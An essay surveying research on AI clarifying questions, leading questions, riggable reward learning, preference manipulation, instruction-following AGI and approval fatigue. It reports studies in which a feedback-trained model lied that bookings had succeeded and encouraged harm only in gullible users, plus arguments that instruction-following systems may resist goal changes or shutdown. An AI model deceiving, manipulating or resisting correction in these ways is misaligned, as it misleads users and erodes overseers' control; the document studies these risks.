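Instead of calculating whether to ask, a model can learn from the results of its questions. *CollabLLM* rewarded each response according to how the next several turns of a simulated conversation went. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) had earlier looked only one exchange ahead in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspected that rating single responses discourages questions, because a full answer that assumes "football" means soccer looks better than a question about which sport the user means, even though that answer wouldn't help someone who meant American football.

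One method for teaching a model when to ask starts with a question that different people could mean in different ways. For each clarifying question the model might ask, it gets replies from simulated users, one for each meaning, and gives each user a final answer. The method compares these clarifying questions with a direct answer and picks the response that satisfies the most users. It picks the direct answer if there is a tie, so the model learns to ask only when asking satisfies more users.

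The table shows F1 scores on factual questions, out of 100, and the average number of messages the model sent. F1 is higher when a model gives the answers that different users expected and lower when it gives wrong ones.

| What the model did | Llama 2 score | Messages | Llama 3 score | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered directly | 21.1 | 1 | 24.8 | 1 |
| Always asked first | 32.8 | 2 | 36.5 | 2 |
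| Chose whether to ask | 24.3 | 1.56 | 29.1 | 1.57 |

The models that chose whether to ask did only somewhat better than those that never asked, although they asked more than half the time. Choosing at random between the always-asking Llama 2 and the direct one, in the same proportions, should score nearly 28, so some of the shortfall must come from the quality of the choosing models' questions or answers. When Zhang and colleagues kept the choosing model but picked at random which questions it answered directly, it scored 23.4, so its learned choices added about one point.

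Asking also helped on questions with only one meaning, raising Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous. But the simulated user had access to the expected answer when it replied. Although the team threw out replies that contained the answer, the rest could still have included hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give.

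### Questions that users can answer

Even a relevant question is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in *Asking What Matters*, using bug reports with important details missing. Someone reporting a bug can usually give their Python version or paste the error message, but probably doesn't know the internal state of the program's cache manager. The team counted a question as answerable if the original, complete report contained the answer.

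Clariti is a small model trained to ask questions about a bug report before a separate programming agent begins work. The training rewarded questions that were answerable and that targeted the kinds of information most closely associated with successful repairs, especially error messages. It penalized questions whose answers were already in the report and questions generic enough to fit any report. The results cover 250 incomplete reports.

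| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Clariti | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

Clariti and GPT-5 did about equally well, with Clariti ahead by three bugs, but Clariti asked 41% fewer questions. Asking more questions didn't reliably help in the team's other tests either. As the number of questions rose, success leveled off and users could answer a smaller share of them.

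Even Clariti's questions were answerable only about 37% of the time, similar to GPT-5's. The complete reports are an imperfect standard, because a real user might know things they never wrote down or might have forgotten what they wrote. But if the figure is roughly right, most of both models' questions wasted the user's time.

When the team removed the reward for answerability, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work by cluttering its instructions. That can't be the full explanation, since GPT-5 Nano's questions were just as rarely answerable but still raised the success rate to 29.6%.

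The number of questions also understates the work for the user. For a report about stray spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 Nano asked for the build commands, any custom scripts and the full chain of files in a single question. GPT-5 asked the user to find out whether the spaces came from the text or from the typesetting program's spacing. Clariti asked for a screenshot, a short example and the software versions. In another case, GPT-5 Nano asked only for information already in the report, GPT-5 asked only for information the user couldn't know, and Clariti asked nothing.

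Other recent benchmarks also try to penalize both asking too little and asking too much. In Pu and colleagues' long tasks, graders flag agents that repeat a question, ask about something the instructions already state, or ask at least three questions for little improvement. *ClarEval* (2026) measures how many of the key questions a programming agent asks and how many turns it needs. *CONTRA* (2026) lets agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, ask up to five questions each, and uses each answer to choose the next question or stop. It reports a better balance between necessary and needless questions than three earlier methods with the same limit, and finds that agents left to decide for themselves often fail to ask necessary ones.

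In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent questions a simulated client and then builds software from scratch. The benchmark gives separate scores for how well the agent can answer questions about the requirements and whether its software passes the client's acceptance tests. This can distinguish an agent that never asked about a requirement from one that asked and got an answer but still built the wrong thing. Before the programming agent sees the simulated client's replies, a second agent checks them for accuracy and completeness, more carefully than most real clients would.

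## Questions that influence the user's answer

The wording of a question can change the user's answer, but the methods for choosing a question treat the answer as a fact that the question uncovers. Suppose a user tells a programming agent that her program keeps crashing. The agent might ask, "Should I look for the cause of the crashes, or set the program to restart after each one?" Or it might ask, "Do you want the quick fix, or should I start taking the program apart?" Both questions offer the same two tasks, but more people would probably choose the restart if asked the second.

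### Why easy instructions pay

Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that a task AI has a reason to ask the second question unless its designers remove that reason. When a goal involves dealing with users, a system can do better by optimizing the users along with everything else. A task AI that takes instructions will predict more success when the instructions are easier, so it benefits from getting users to give it easier ones.

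Suppose the agent finds the cause of a crash 50% of the time and succeeds in setting up a restart 95% of the time. Under neutral wording, 70% of users ask for the cause and 30% for the restart, so the agent's expected success is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.635. Under the leading question, half of all users switch from the hard task to the easy one.

| Wording | Users who ask for the cause | Users who ask for the restart | Success at what users asked for | Success at what users would have asked for under neutral wording |
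|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| Leading | 20% | 80% | 0.86 | 0.385 |

In the last column, the agent gets no credit for restarts given to people who switched because of the wording. That leaves 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.385, so the leading question now does worse than the neutral one.

The value-of-information formula has the same weakness if its utility measures success at whatever the user asks for. The system can then gain by wording its question to make the easy answers more likely. In the example of the old logs, the utility depended on which files the user meant, so the system would have gained nothing by pushing her toward either answer.

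An agent could pick up this habit without planning to mislead. If training rewards completed tasks and the agent varies how it words its questions, the questions that lead to easy tasks will earn more reward and become more common.

### Which wording is neutral

To use the corrected score, someone has to choose the neutral wording. Suppose a third version of the question mentions the restart first, and 55% of users then ask for the cause and 45% for the restart. This version scores 0.70 when judged by the answers it gets, but only 0.56 when judged against the original wording, because 15% of users switched. If the designers had chosen the third version as their standard instead, the original would have scored 0.56, so the calculation can't show which of the two wordings is leading.

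The corrected score also discourages the agent from giving users honest information. Suppose the agent truthfully adds that it finds the cause of such crashes only half the time, and this persuades 30% of all users to choose the restart instead. Its corrected score falls to 0.485, even though many of those users would be glad to have been warned. The designers could include the success rates in the standard question, but then they would have to decide whether to also mention that each restart loses unsaved work.

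*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, balanced each question by offering two options and describing a benefit and a downside of each. GPT-5 drafted three candidates for each of 18 questions, and two researchers chose the ones that best brought out preferences relevant to the decision. This format is sensible, but someone still has to choose which benefit and downside to mention.

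### Looking at the finger

A system that learns its task from a person's reactions may end up pursuing the reactions instead. For example, a system shown examples of gloves could learn "whatever makes the user press the button". Alignment researchers call this the problem of "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". In their example, one user holds strawberries and other objects up to a camera, and a second user in a control room presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. Later, the system must find strawberries by itself. If it has learned to pursue the button presses, it might study the person in the control room and find some other way to get the button pressed.

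More examples can make this worse. If the second user sees 1,000 objects and mistakes five wax strawberries for real ones, "strawberries" explains 995 of the user's responses, while "whatever makes the user press the button" explains all 1,000. A learner that only fits its data will choose the wrong concept.

One suggested remedy is to require the learned concept to relate the object to the button without going through the second user. But the button depends on the object only because that user is watching. The designers would need some way to mark her in the system's model of the world, so that the system could leave out her mistakes and moods but keep her knowledge of fruit.

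A system can also influence whether the user approves a plan by choosing what to tell them about it. It has a reason to leave out the plan's drawbacks if it aims only to get approval, but a reason to mention them if it aims for plans the user would be right to approve.

### Questions that do harm by themselves

Even a sincere question can harm the user. Arbital gives the example of a hypothetical system that is working out its user's extrapolated volition. The system tells her that, in one scenario, her more intelligent self would want her to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, which might change her mind about some things. It then asks whether she thinks that is a valid argument. Checking the argument is meant to protect her, but if she does so by looking at the spiral, it may alter the judgment she needs to answer.

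This can happen even if the system isn't hostile. It was searching for things that would change the user's mind, and some of those may change it without giving her a good reason. A wider search is more likely to find something that does this.

Nobody has shown that such a spiral exists, but ordinary questions can do harm in a similar way. A woman who has taken a genetic test and doesn't want to know the result could learn it when an assistant asks whether to book her a specialist, and by then she can't decline the information. Having somebody else read the question first would protect her, but in the spiral case it would only move the danger to that person. The assistant could also ask her what she wants to hear about before any result arrives.

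### Learning an objective while acting on it

A system that questions its user learns its objective while pursuing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what can go wrong in such systems. The paper treats a learning process as a rule that uses the system's history *h*, meaning everything it has done and observed, to assign a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R that might be the right one.

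A learning process is *riggable* if the system's actions can change the reward function it learns on average. The crash agent's process is riggable because the agent's choice of wording can lower the probability of "find the cause" from 70% to 20%.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle the reward function and the history only provides evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

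Here μ is one way the world might be, and the sum is over all such μ. The system's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but not which reward function belongs to each μ.

In the paper's running example, a child will become whichever the first parent they ask recommends, a banker or a doctor. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. If the parents agree, asking either one uncovers a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask first.

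Ruling out rigging doesn't stop an agent from switching to an easier objective. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent should try to win with the color it gets. Before the toss, it can reverse its objective so that it earns the reward if its *opponent* wins. The process is unriggable because the chance that the objective will be a win for white is one half whatever the agent does. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the objective.

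Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on the career problem in a small grid. Reaching a pile of money gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, reaching a stethoscope gives a reward of 1 if medicine is, and each step subtracts 0.1. They compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose objective is determined by what the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The last two columns of the table treat the mother's answer as correct.

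| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own count | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows it | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows it | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each parent, with equal chances | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

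In the first case, the ordinary agent makes a detour to ask a question whose answer it already knows, because its objective becomes "banker" only once the mother has said so. In the second, it avoids asking because it knows that would change its objective to "doctor", which yields little reward. A system with a riggable process may therefore ask pointless questions or skip essential ones. The paper also mentions an algorithm that earns reward when a user enters the correct password, so it has a reason to tell the user the password while asking for it.

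The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an agent to maximize the reward that will be written in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if they instead tell it to maximize the reward that *would have been* written there had they never switched it on. Scoring the crash agent against neutral answers applies the same idea.

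This method gives up flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the system runs. Designers would therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But users who specify a task through dialogue should be free to change their requirements as they go.

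### When the user's preferences change

An uninfluenceable process also needs a fixed fact for the system to discover, but the system's actions may change people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of step-by-step decisions to cover this. In the extended model, each action can change the person's "cognitive state" as well as the outside world. That state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and it determines how the person rates what happens.

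For example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates seeing more of them at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him, because it gets −100 + 100 + 100 over three steps. No policy is best by the standards of both versions of Bob, and we can't tell from the numbers which version to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable when the same numbers come with a different story. The numbers would also fit a boy who hates his first violin lesson and loves all the later ones.

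The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose ratings count.

| Whose ratings count | What the rule gives up or risks |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to turn people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | It ignores every earlier objection, so influence pays even sooner |
| The person at the start | It can lock in early preferences and prevent a legitimate change of mind |
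| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve their preferences beyond that, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, if their preferences develop just as they would have without the system | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later steps | The system is less capable, and tricks with an immediate payoff, such as clickbait, still work |
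| One chosen version of the person, such as an idealized self | Somebody has to choose the version, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |

A system that judges outcomes by what the user wanted at the start can also change the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him while he is miserable.

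Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence against what would have happened if it had done nothing. This works for Bob, whose opinions would have developed somehow without the system. It is less useful for a clarifying question, because users who aren't asked give no answer to compare. The designers would still need to pick some question as the baseline.

### Removing the incentive to act through the user

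Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid deciding which preferences a user ought to have. They call part of a system's surroundings *delicate* if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and deliberate changes to it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method rewards a system for the effects of its actions, except those that work through the delicate part. The designers estimate how that part would have developed under some default behavior, then score each action as if the part had developed that way.

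They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. If the person's position counts as delicate, the method scores the short path as though the person were still there. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

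For the crash agent, the delicate part would be the user's choice of task. Both wordings would then score 0.635, because the method substitutes the neutral answers in either case. The agent would have no reason to prefer either wording, so it might still ask the leading question by chance or because it is shorter.

The method therefore works only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning accidental influence rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simulated content recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, and it didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

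Designers also give up any reward that depends on the forbidden route, which is 9 points in the ice cream example. They need a default behavior they trust and a way to predict what it would have led to. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure these effects, so designers also need a simulation or further assumptions.

### What a model learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if training rewarded it for pleasing them. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated the model with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained it on these ratings, then repeated the cycle.

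In one group of conversations, users asked for a booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask for more information as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip with leading questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" It learned to do this from feedback alone, without anyone telling it to avoid difficult bookings.

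The team then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking. Users who are talked out of a trip may never suspect anything, although they would discover a lie about a booking when they had no ticket.

In another experiment, modeled on therapy sessions, only 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent. It encouraged them in harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), it scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the model's harmful encouragement but could improve its test scores.

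These results show that ordinary training can produce manipulative strategies within a few rounds, targeted at a small minority of users, but not how often this happens in practice. The team wrote the rules by which simulated users rewarded harm, and says some of those rules were unrealistic. Larger models from the Gemma 2 family learned similar behavior, but all the models in the study are old and small by current standards. The team also didn't test clarifying questions about an ambiguous task, though the failed bookings are similar.

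### Persuasion is a different ability

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive more recent models are when instructed to persuade. In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had done about eight hours of paid preparation. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

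This is evidence that models can persuade, but it doesn't show that they do so in their clarifying questions. The AI's advantage also came at least partly from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. In another condition, the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. That advantage matters little in a one-line question but much more in a long plan with a page of supporting reasons. The people in these experiments were also largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

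Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among people the team surveyed again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A temporary effect is still a problem when a user is approving a plan, because it only has to last until the system carries out the plan.

### Where advice ends and manipulation begins

A ban on manipulation needs a definition of manipulation. Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that nobody has found a principled line between good and bad ways of changing people's goals, and that there may not be one.

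Byrnes starts with how people ordinarily distinguish manipulation from counsel. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. Byrnes thinks this picture treats a person's will as a starting point with no causes of its own, when people's deepest wishes actually depend on their biology and circumstances. A system that could model a person well would predict how each thing it might say would change them. He adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

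He then reviews several possible definitions. One compares what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but even plain facts can change what someone wants. Another compares it with what they would conclude after ideal reflection. This has the same problems as extrapolated volition, and Byrnes doesn't know how to train a system to aim at it. A third requires the AI not to care what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes finds this attractive, but he wants advanced AI to explain unfamiliar truths to people, and he doubts it could do so without caring whether they understood. Beliefs and wishes are so closely connected that caring about one affects the other.

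Instead of relying on a definition of manipulation, an AI could learn which interactions people consider manipulative. Byrnes worries that a system with a strong goal of its own would gradually shift those judgments while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

One commenter replied that deception, at least, can be described without any theory of free will. In this description, one party communicates falsehoods or partial truths, the other predictably forms false beliefs, and acting on those beliefs serves the first party's preferences. This covers the button and the model that lied about bookings. It less clearly covers the crash agent's leading question, which contains no false statement and may leave the user with no false belief.

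Another commenter accepted that there is no sharp line but thought people could manage without one. A user could tell an obedient AI not to influence her in ways she would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases so that she can rule on them. A skeptic replied with the example of an AI whose goal is a future full of pink ponies. It would look for ways to influence her that she wouldn't object to at the time, even if she would reject the whole process if someone described it to her today. It might also steer her away from asking the question that would make her switch it off. The commenter who made the proposal thought an AI that prioritized following instructions over ponies wouldn't do this. So the proposal depends on the system already having mostly the right goal, and it works better for correcting small faults than for containing a system that is working against its user.

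A third reply is that a natural definition probably exists, even though nobody knows it. A general intelligence has to break problems into smaller ones, and it would work badly if the part solving one subproblem kept taking over the others. Some principle must prevent that, and it might also apply between an AI and a person. Byrnes answered that human minds aren't made of such separate parts. People keep the larger goal in the background while they work on a piece of it, and notice when the two conflict.

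Byrnes writes about a hypothetical AI modeled on the human brain and declines to comment on language models. His objection to an indifferent AI is also weaker when the AI asks clarifying questions than when it gives advice. The crash agent can try to make sure its user understands both options without preferring either.

Designers could test whether an agent has a stake in the user's answer without first agreeing on a neutral wording. They could assign several wordings to users at random, measure how each one shifts the answers, and check whether the agent favors the wordings that lead to the tasks it finds easiest. An agent that honestly warned users about its low success rate on harder tasks would show the same pattern, so someone would still have to read the questions to tell the two cases apart.

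## When the user's check can be dropped

A system that can predict its user's answer can act on the prediction instead of asking her. This saves her time and avoids leading her with a badly worded question. Christiano proposed such a system in the discussion below Arbital's article on task AIs, and he and Yudkowsky argued at length about whether it would be safe.

### Acting on predicted answers

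Christiano calls his modified task AI a *pseudo-genie* because it consults a person only occasionally and otherwise acts on the reply it predicts. Suppose a task AI clearing out a house would ask the owner about each of 100 boxes. A pseudo-genie that consults her 1% of the time would ask about one box on average and act on its predictions of her answers for the rest.

He favored predicting answers mainly because the human effort could grow quickly if people had to make every decision. If each decision depended on three others and the advice went five levels deep, one decision at the top would require 363 more. He also doubted that a system could carry out instructions well unless it could predict its user about equally well. Even to follow an order to do no harm, it must predict what the user would call harm.

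Christiano's *weak claim* is that a catastrophe requires either a wrong prediction or a flaw in the original genie. This is nearly true by construction, because a pseudo-genie that predicts every answer correctly does what the original would have done. His *strong claim* is that, if the person behaves sensibly and the original is safe, a catastrophe requires a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong. This claim matters more because no predictor is always right.

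An ordinary misprediction might lead the system to throw away a lamp that the owner would have kept. An obvious misprediction would be that she'd agree to burn the house down to save time. Christiano thought that even a weak model of people would rule out obvious mistakes. He expected a pseudo-genie not to predict any instruction that would foreseeably kill its user, except in very unusual cases, and he doubted that "losing control of my machines" was much harder to recognize as a bad result than dying. He set aside the problem that a system might believe it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the user, and so predict bizarre answers.

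Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim. He agreed that if a task AI could reliably predict all its orders, designers could probably convert it into a pseudo-genie without much further work. But he didn't expect the systems that people would actually build to predict their users reliably at the most critical moments.

One reason is that people learn from the questions they answer. An owner who had answered every question would know by the ninetieth box that the system treats anything unopened for five years as rubbish, and she would look more carefully. The pseudo-genie's owner never saw those exchanges, so if it consults her about the ninetieth box, she answers without that knowledge. It could instead predict what an experienced owner would say, but there is no experienced owner to test the prediction against.

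Yudkowsky also imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again. This guess is reasonable given its data, though absurd to anyone who can see the balls. The barrels stand for aspects of people's values that their earlier answers don't settle. The strong claim therefore depends on who decides which predictions are obviously wrong, since a mistake that is obvious to a person can be impossible to detect from the AI's data.

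A cautious predictor would keep some doubt about the tenth barrel. After nine reds in a row, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for repeated observations, gives a 1 in 11 chance that the next barrel isn't red. After 999 reds, the chance falls to 1 in 1,001. A long record of agreement makes the system more confident about every barrel, including the one that is different.

Christiano argued that a system better than people at everything would have no reason to involve them, because they would contribute only abilities it already had. Yudkowsky agreed that early systems would need people for their abilities. He thought later ones might still need people for their values, since greater intelligence alone might not settle what to value.

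### Objections that almost never come up

Yudkowsky's remaining example is something important that a person would say in only one round out of 100. Suppose that at each box there is a 1% chance that the owner says, "Stop, let's put everything in storage and decide later." Over 100 boxes, the chance that she says it at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But at any single box, she most likely won't object. A pseudo-genie that always assumes the most likely answer is right 99% of the time, but it never predicts the objection and clears out the whole house.

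The system could instead *sample* its predicted answers, so that it draws an objection 1% of the time. Then 63% of its simulated moves would include at least one objection, the same share as in real moves. This fixes the example, because "stop" has much the same effect whichever box prompts it. But sampling doesn't help when the user would object to one particular box. Suppose one box contains her father's letters, and the system can't tell which, so it gives every box a 1% chance of an objection. The sampled objections will mostly save boxes of old cables, and the system will throw the letters away 99% of the time.

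Sampling also copies any error in the probabilities. If the system estimates the chance of "stop" at 0.01% per box when the true chance is 1%, the objection will occur in about 1% of its simulated moves.

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would notice when an objection was overdue. If the owner always says "stop" eventually, the probability that she says it next should rise with each box at which she hasn't. Yudkowsky thought that a system with patchy knowledge of people might miss this. The missing objection may also never become glaring in any one round, with only a slow decline over a million simulated rounds.

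Christiano had suggested training a classifier to recognize instructions that a person would have even a 1% chance of vigorously opposing. A system could use it to decide when to consult the real owner. In the case of the letters, it would ask about all 100 boxes. If it could tell that 95 boxes hold only packaging and that each of the other five has a 20% chance of an objection, it would need to ask about only those five. To drop most of the checks safely, the system has to know where objections are likely, and it can't learn that just from how often she says yes.

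### Do what I mean and check

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, would keep the check and make it part of the system's goal. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he describes a "do what I mean and check" (DWIMAC) system, which learns what people tend to mean by what they say and aims to do it. It doesn't try to serve their deepest wishes. Even being helpful isn't supposed to be its goal, because it would then have to decide for itself what counts as help.

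Herd compares a do-what-I-mean AI to a good employee. When the boss first asks for a set of reports, the employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. If the boss wants higher sales of one model, the employee doesn't get them by taking customers away from another model. If the boss asks for a European division, the employee presents possible plans before committing to one, because each plan opens some opportunities and closes others. The employee also doesn't spend the whole budget or turn off their phone, because the boss might want to change the instructions.

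Accurately predicting people's answers can't replace a check when they want to make the choice themselves. The employee may be quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, but still doesn't arrange a month of cover without asking. The boss might well have said yes, as predicted, but would still resent that someone else made the decision.

People would keep the system aligned as it improves by ordering it to tell the truth, asking how it would interpret various commands, and having it review the likely consequences of its plans. They would repeat these steps with each improvement. This takes time, so the proposal assumes the system improves from roughly human ability to far beyond it over months or years.

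Herd warns that a system that is deceptive from the start could answer all these questions falsely, and that replacing its underlying model with a new design could introduce faults that nobody sees. A system that took "follow instructions" to an extreme might kill its user after the first order so that nobody could interrupt it, or manipulate her into giving orders it preferred. The proposal also leaves power with whoever gives the orders, and Herd worries that these people could be vicious or that rivals could compete for control. One reader added that a DWIMAC system wouldn't react to dangers that develop too fast for anyone to give an order. In such an emergency, it may be better for the system to act on its prediction of the user's answer than to wait for her to reply.

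Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI shutdown, asked Herd why following instructions should be much simpler, and so easier to instill, than caring about the good of humanity. Herd answered that guessing what one person meant by one request is far simpler than working out what all of humanity wants for all time. He thought language models could nearly do this already, and that checking with the user before important actions would make up the difference. But the system must also have following instructions as its ultimate goal, and that seemed to be the hard part. Herd agreed it was hard but thought it achievable in some designs. He added that a goal people can specify accurately removes one common cause of failure. He explained why the goal is easier to describe, but said less about how to instill it.

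A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd considered the approach harder than he had first thought, and also more likely to be the one developers try. His main new worry was that training rewards a model for carrying out the *latest* instruction. A capable system with that goal has a reason to resist any change to it, because it can't finish the task if someone gives it another goal. Designers could make the *next* instruction its priority, but then it would have a reason to resist shutdown, which would prevent it from receiving one. Thornley had granted that an instruction-following system would also obey shutdown orders, but Herd's later argument shows that this isn't automatic.

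Herd's tentative fix is a ranked list of standing orders. The system's first priority is to shut down if told to, its second is to stay open to new instructions, and its third is to carry out the latest one. He admits this feels like "a clumsy hack". The order to shut down would work much like Shah's layer of literal obedience.

Anyone who can jailbreak the system, meaning trick it into ignoring its restrictions, could command it, and training that emphasizes obedience might make this worse. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and a system with a memory could reinterpret that mixture of goals over time in ways nobody can predict. Herd still thought instruction-following might be the best realistic choice for a first system, which could then help people align later ones with human values. A commenter objected that instruction-following does nothing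 about conflicts between people. If the user approves a plan that harms a stranger, the check has worked as designed, so the commenter wanted the system itself to weigh harm to others.

### The Valley of Dangerous Complacency

Asking for approval is easy for the system, but somebody has to read the request, and people read less carefully when the answer is nearly always yes. Arbital calls this danger the Valley of Dangerous Complacency. A system in the valley is almost always right but occasionally very wrong, and its user is no longer alert to serious errors when she checks. The table uses invented catch rates to show how improving the system can then make the outcome worse.

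| How often the system is wrong | Errors in 10,000 tasks | Share the user catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 1% | 100 | None, because she has stopped checking | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10 | None | 10 |

The system that is wrong 1% of the time makes a fifth as many errors as the first system, but 30 more errors get past the user. If she still catches only 20% of errors, the system's error rate has to fall below 0.625% before fewer than 50 get past her.

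The more accurate system can still be better overall even though its user misses more errors, because she has far fewer errors to deal with. She catches 450 with the less accurate system and 20 with the more accurate one. If a missed error does *m* times as much harm as a caught one, the total harm is 450 + 50*m* for the less accurate system and 20 + 80*m* for the other. The more accurate system is worse only when *m* exceeds about 14. A missed typo in a letter is unlikely to be 14 times as harmful as a caught one, but a missed database deletion easily could be.

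Arbital warns that people might skip the check when the system's guesses are right only 99% of the time, not 99.999999%. A user who compared 300 predicted answers with her real ones and found no mismatch could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such predictions are wrong. The pseudo-genie's occasional real consultations could supply these comparisons, provided she answered carefully. She would need about 300 million comparisons without a mismatch to be as confident of the higher figure. A good record can therefore justify dropping the check when mistakes do little harm. Where a single mistake could be disastrous, no feasible record is long enough, and designers have to limit the damage in some other way.

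A system that never failed would create another risk, which Arbital calls *moral hazard*. If wishes come true instantly, without effort or danger, people may be tempted to wish for things they shouldn't. Suppose a manager can get a summary of a rival's private messages by typing one sentence. Before, she would have needed help from a colleague, who might have refused. A check at least makes her read what she is about to do, but it won't stop her from doing something wrong on purpose if it only asks "Is this what you meant?"

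### How carefully people check

Complacency about automation is much older than AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it to an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the more its operators' skill and awareness decline, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to agree with a decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. The paper cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. It is a position paper that collects other people's evidence, some of which is preliminary.

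Research on computer security supports the same conclusion. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people accepted consent forms without much thought when the forms looked like familiar boilerplate. With agents, the request may also lack information the user needs to judge it. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a folder and, an hour later, asks to share the folder with a contractor. The request seems harmless to a user who has forgotten that the folder contains the list.

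The largest figures on agents come from Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

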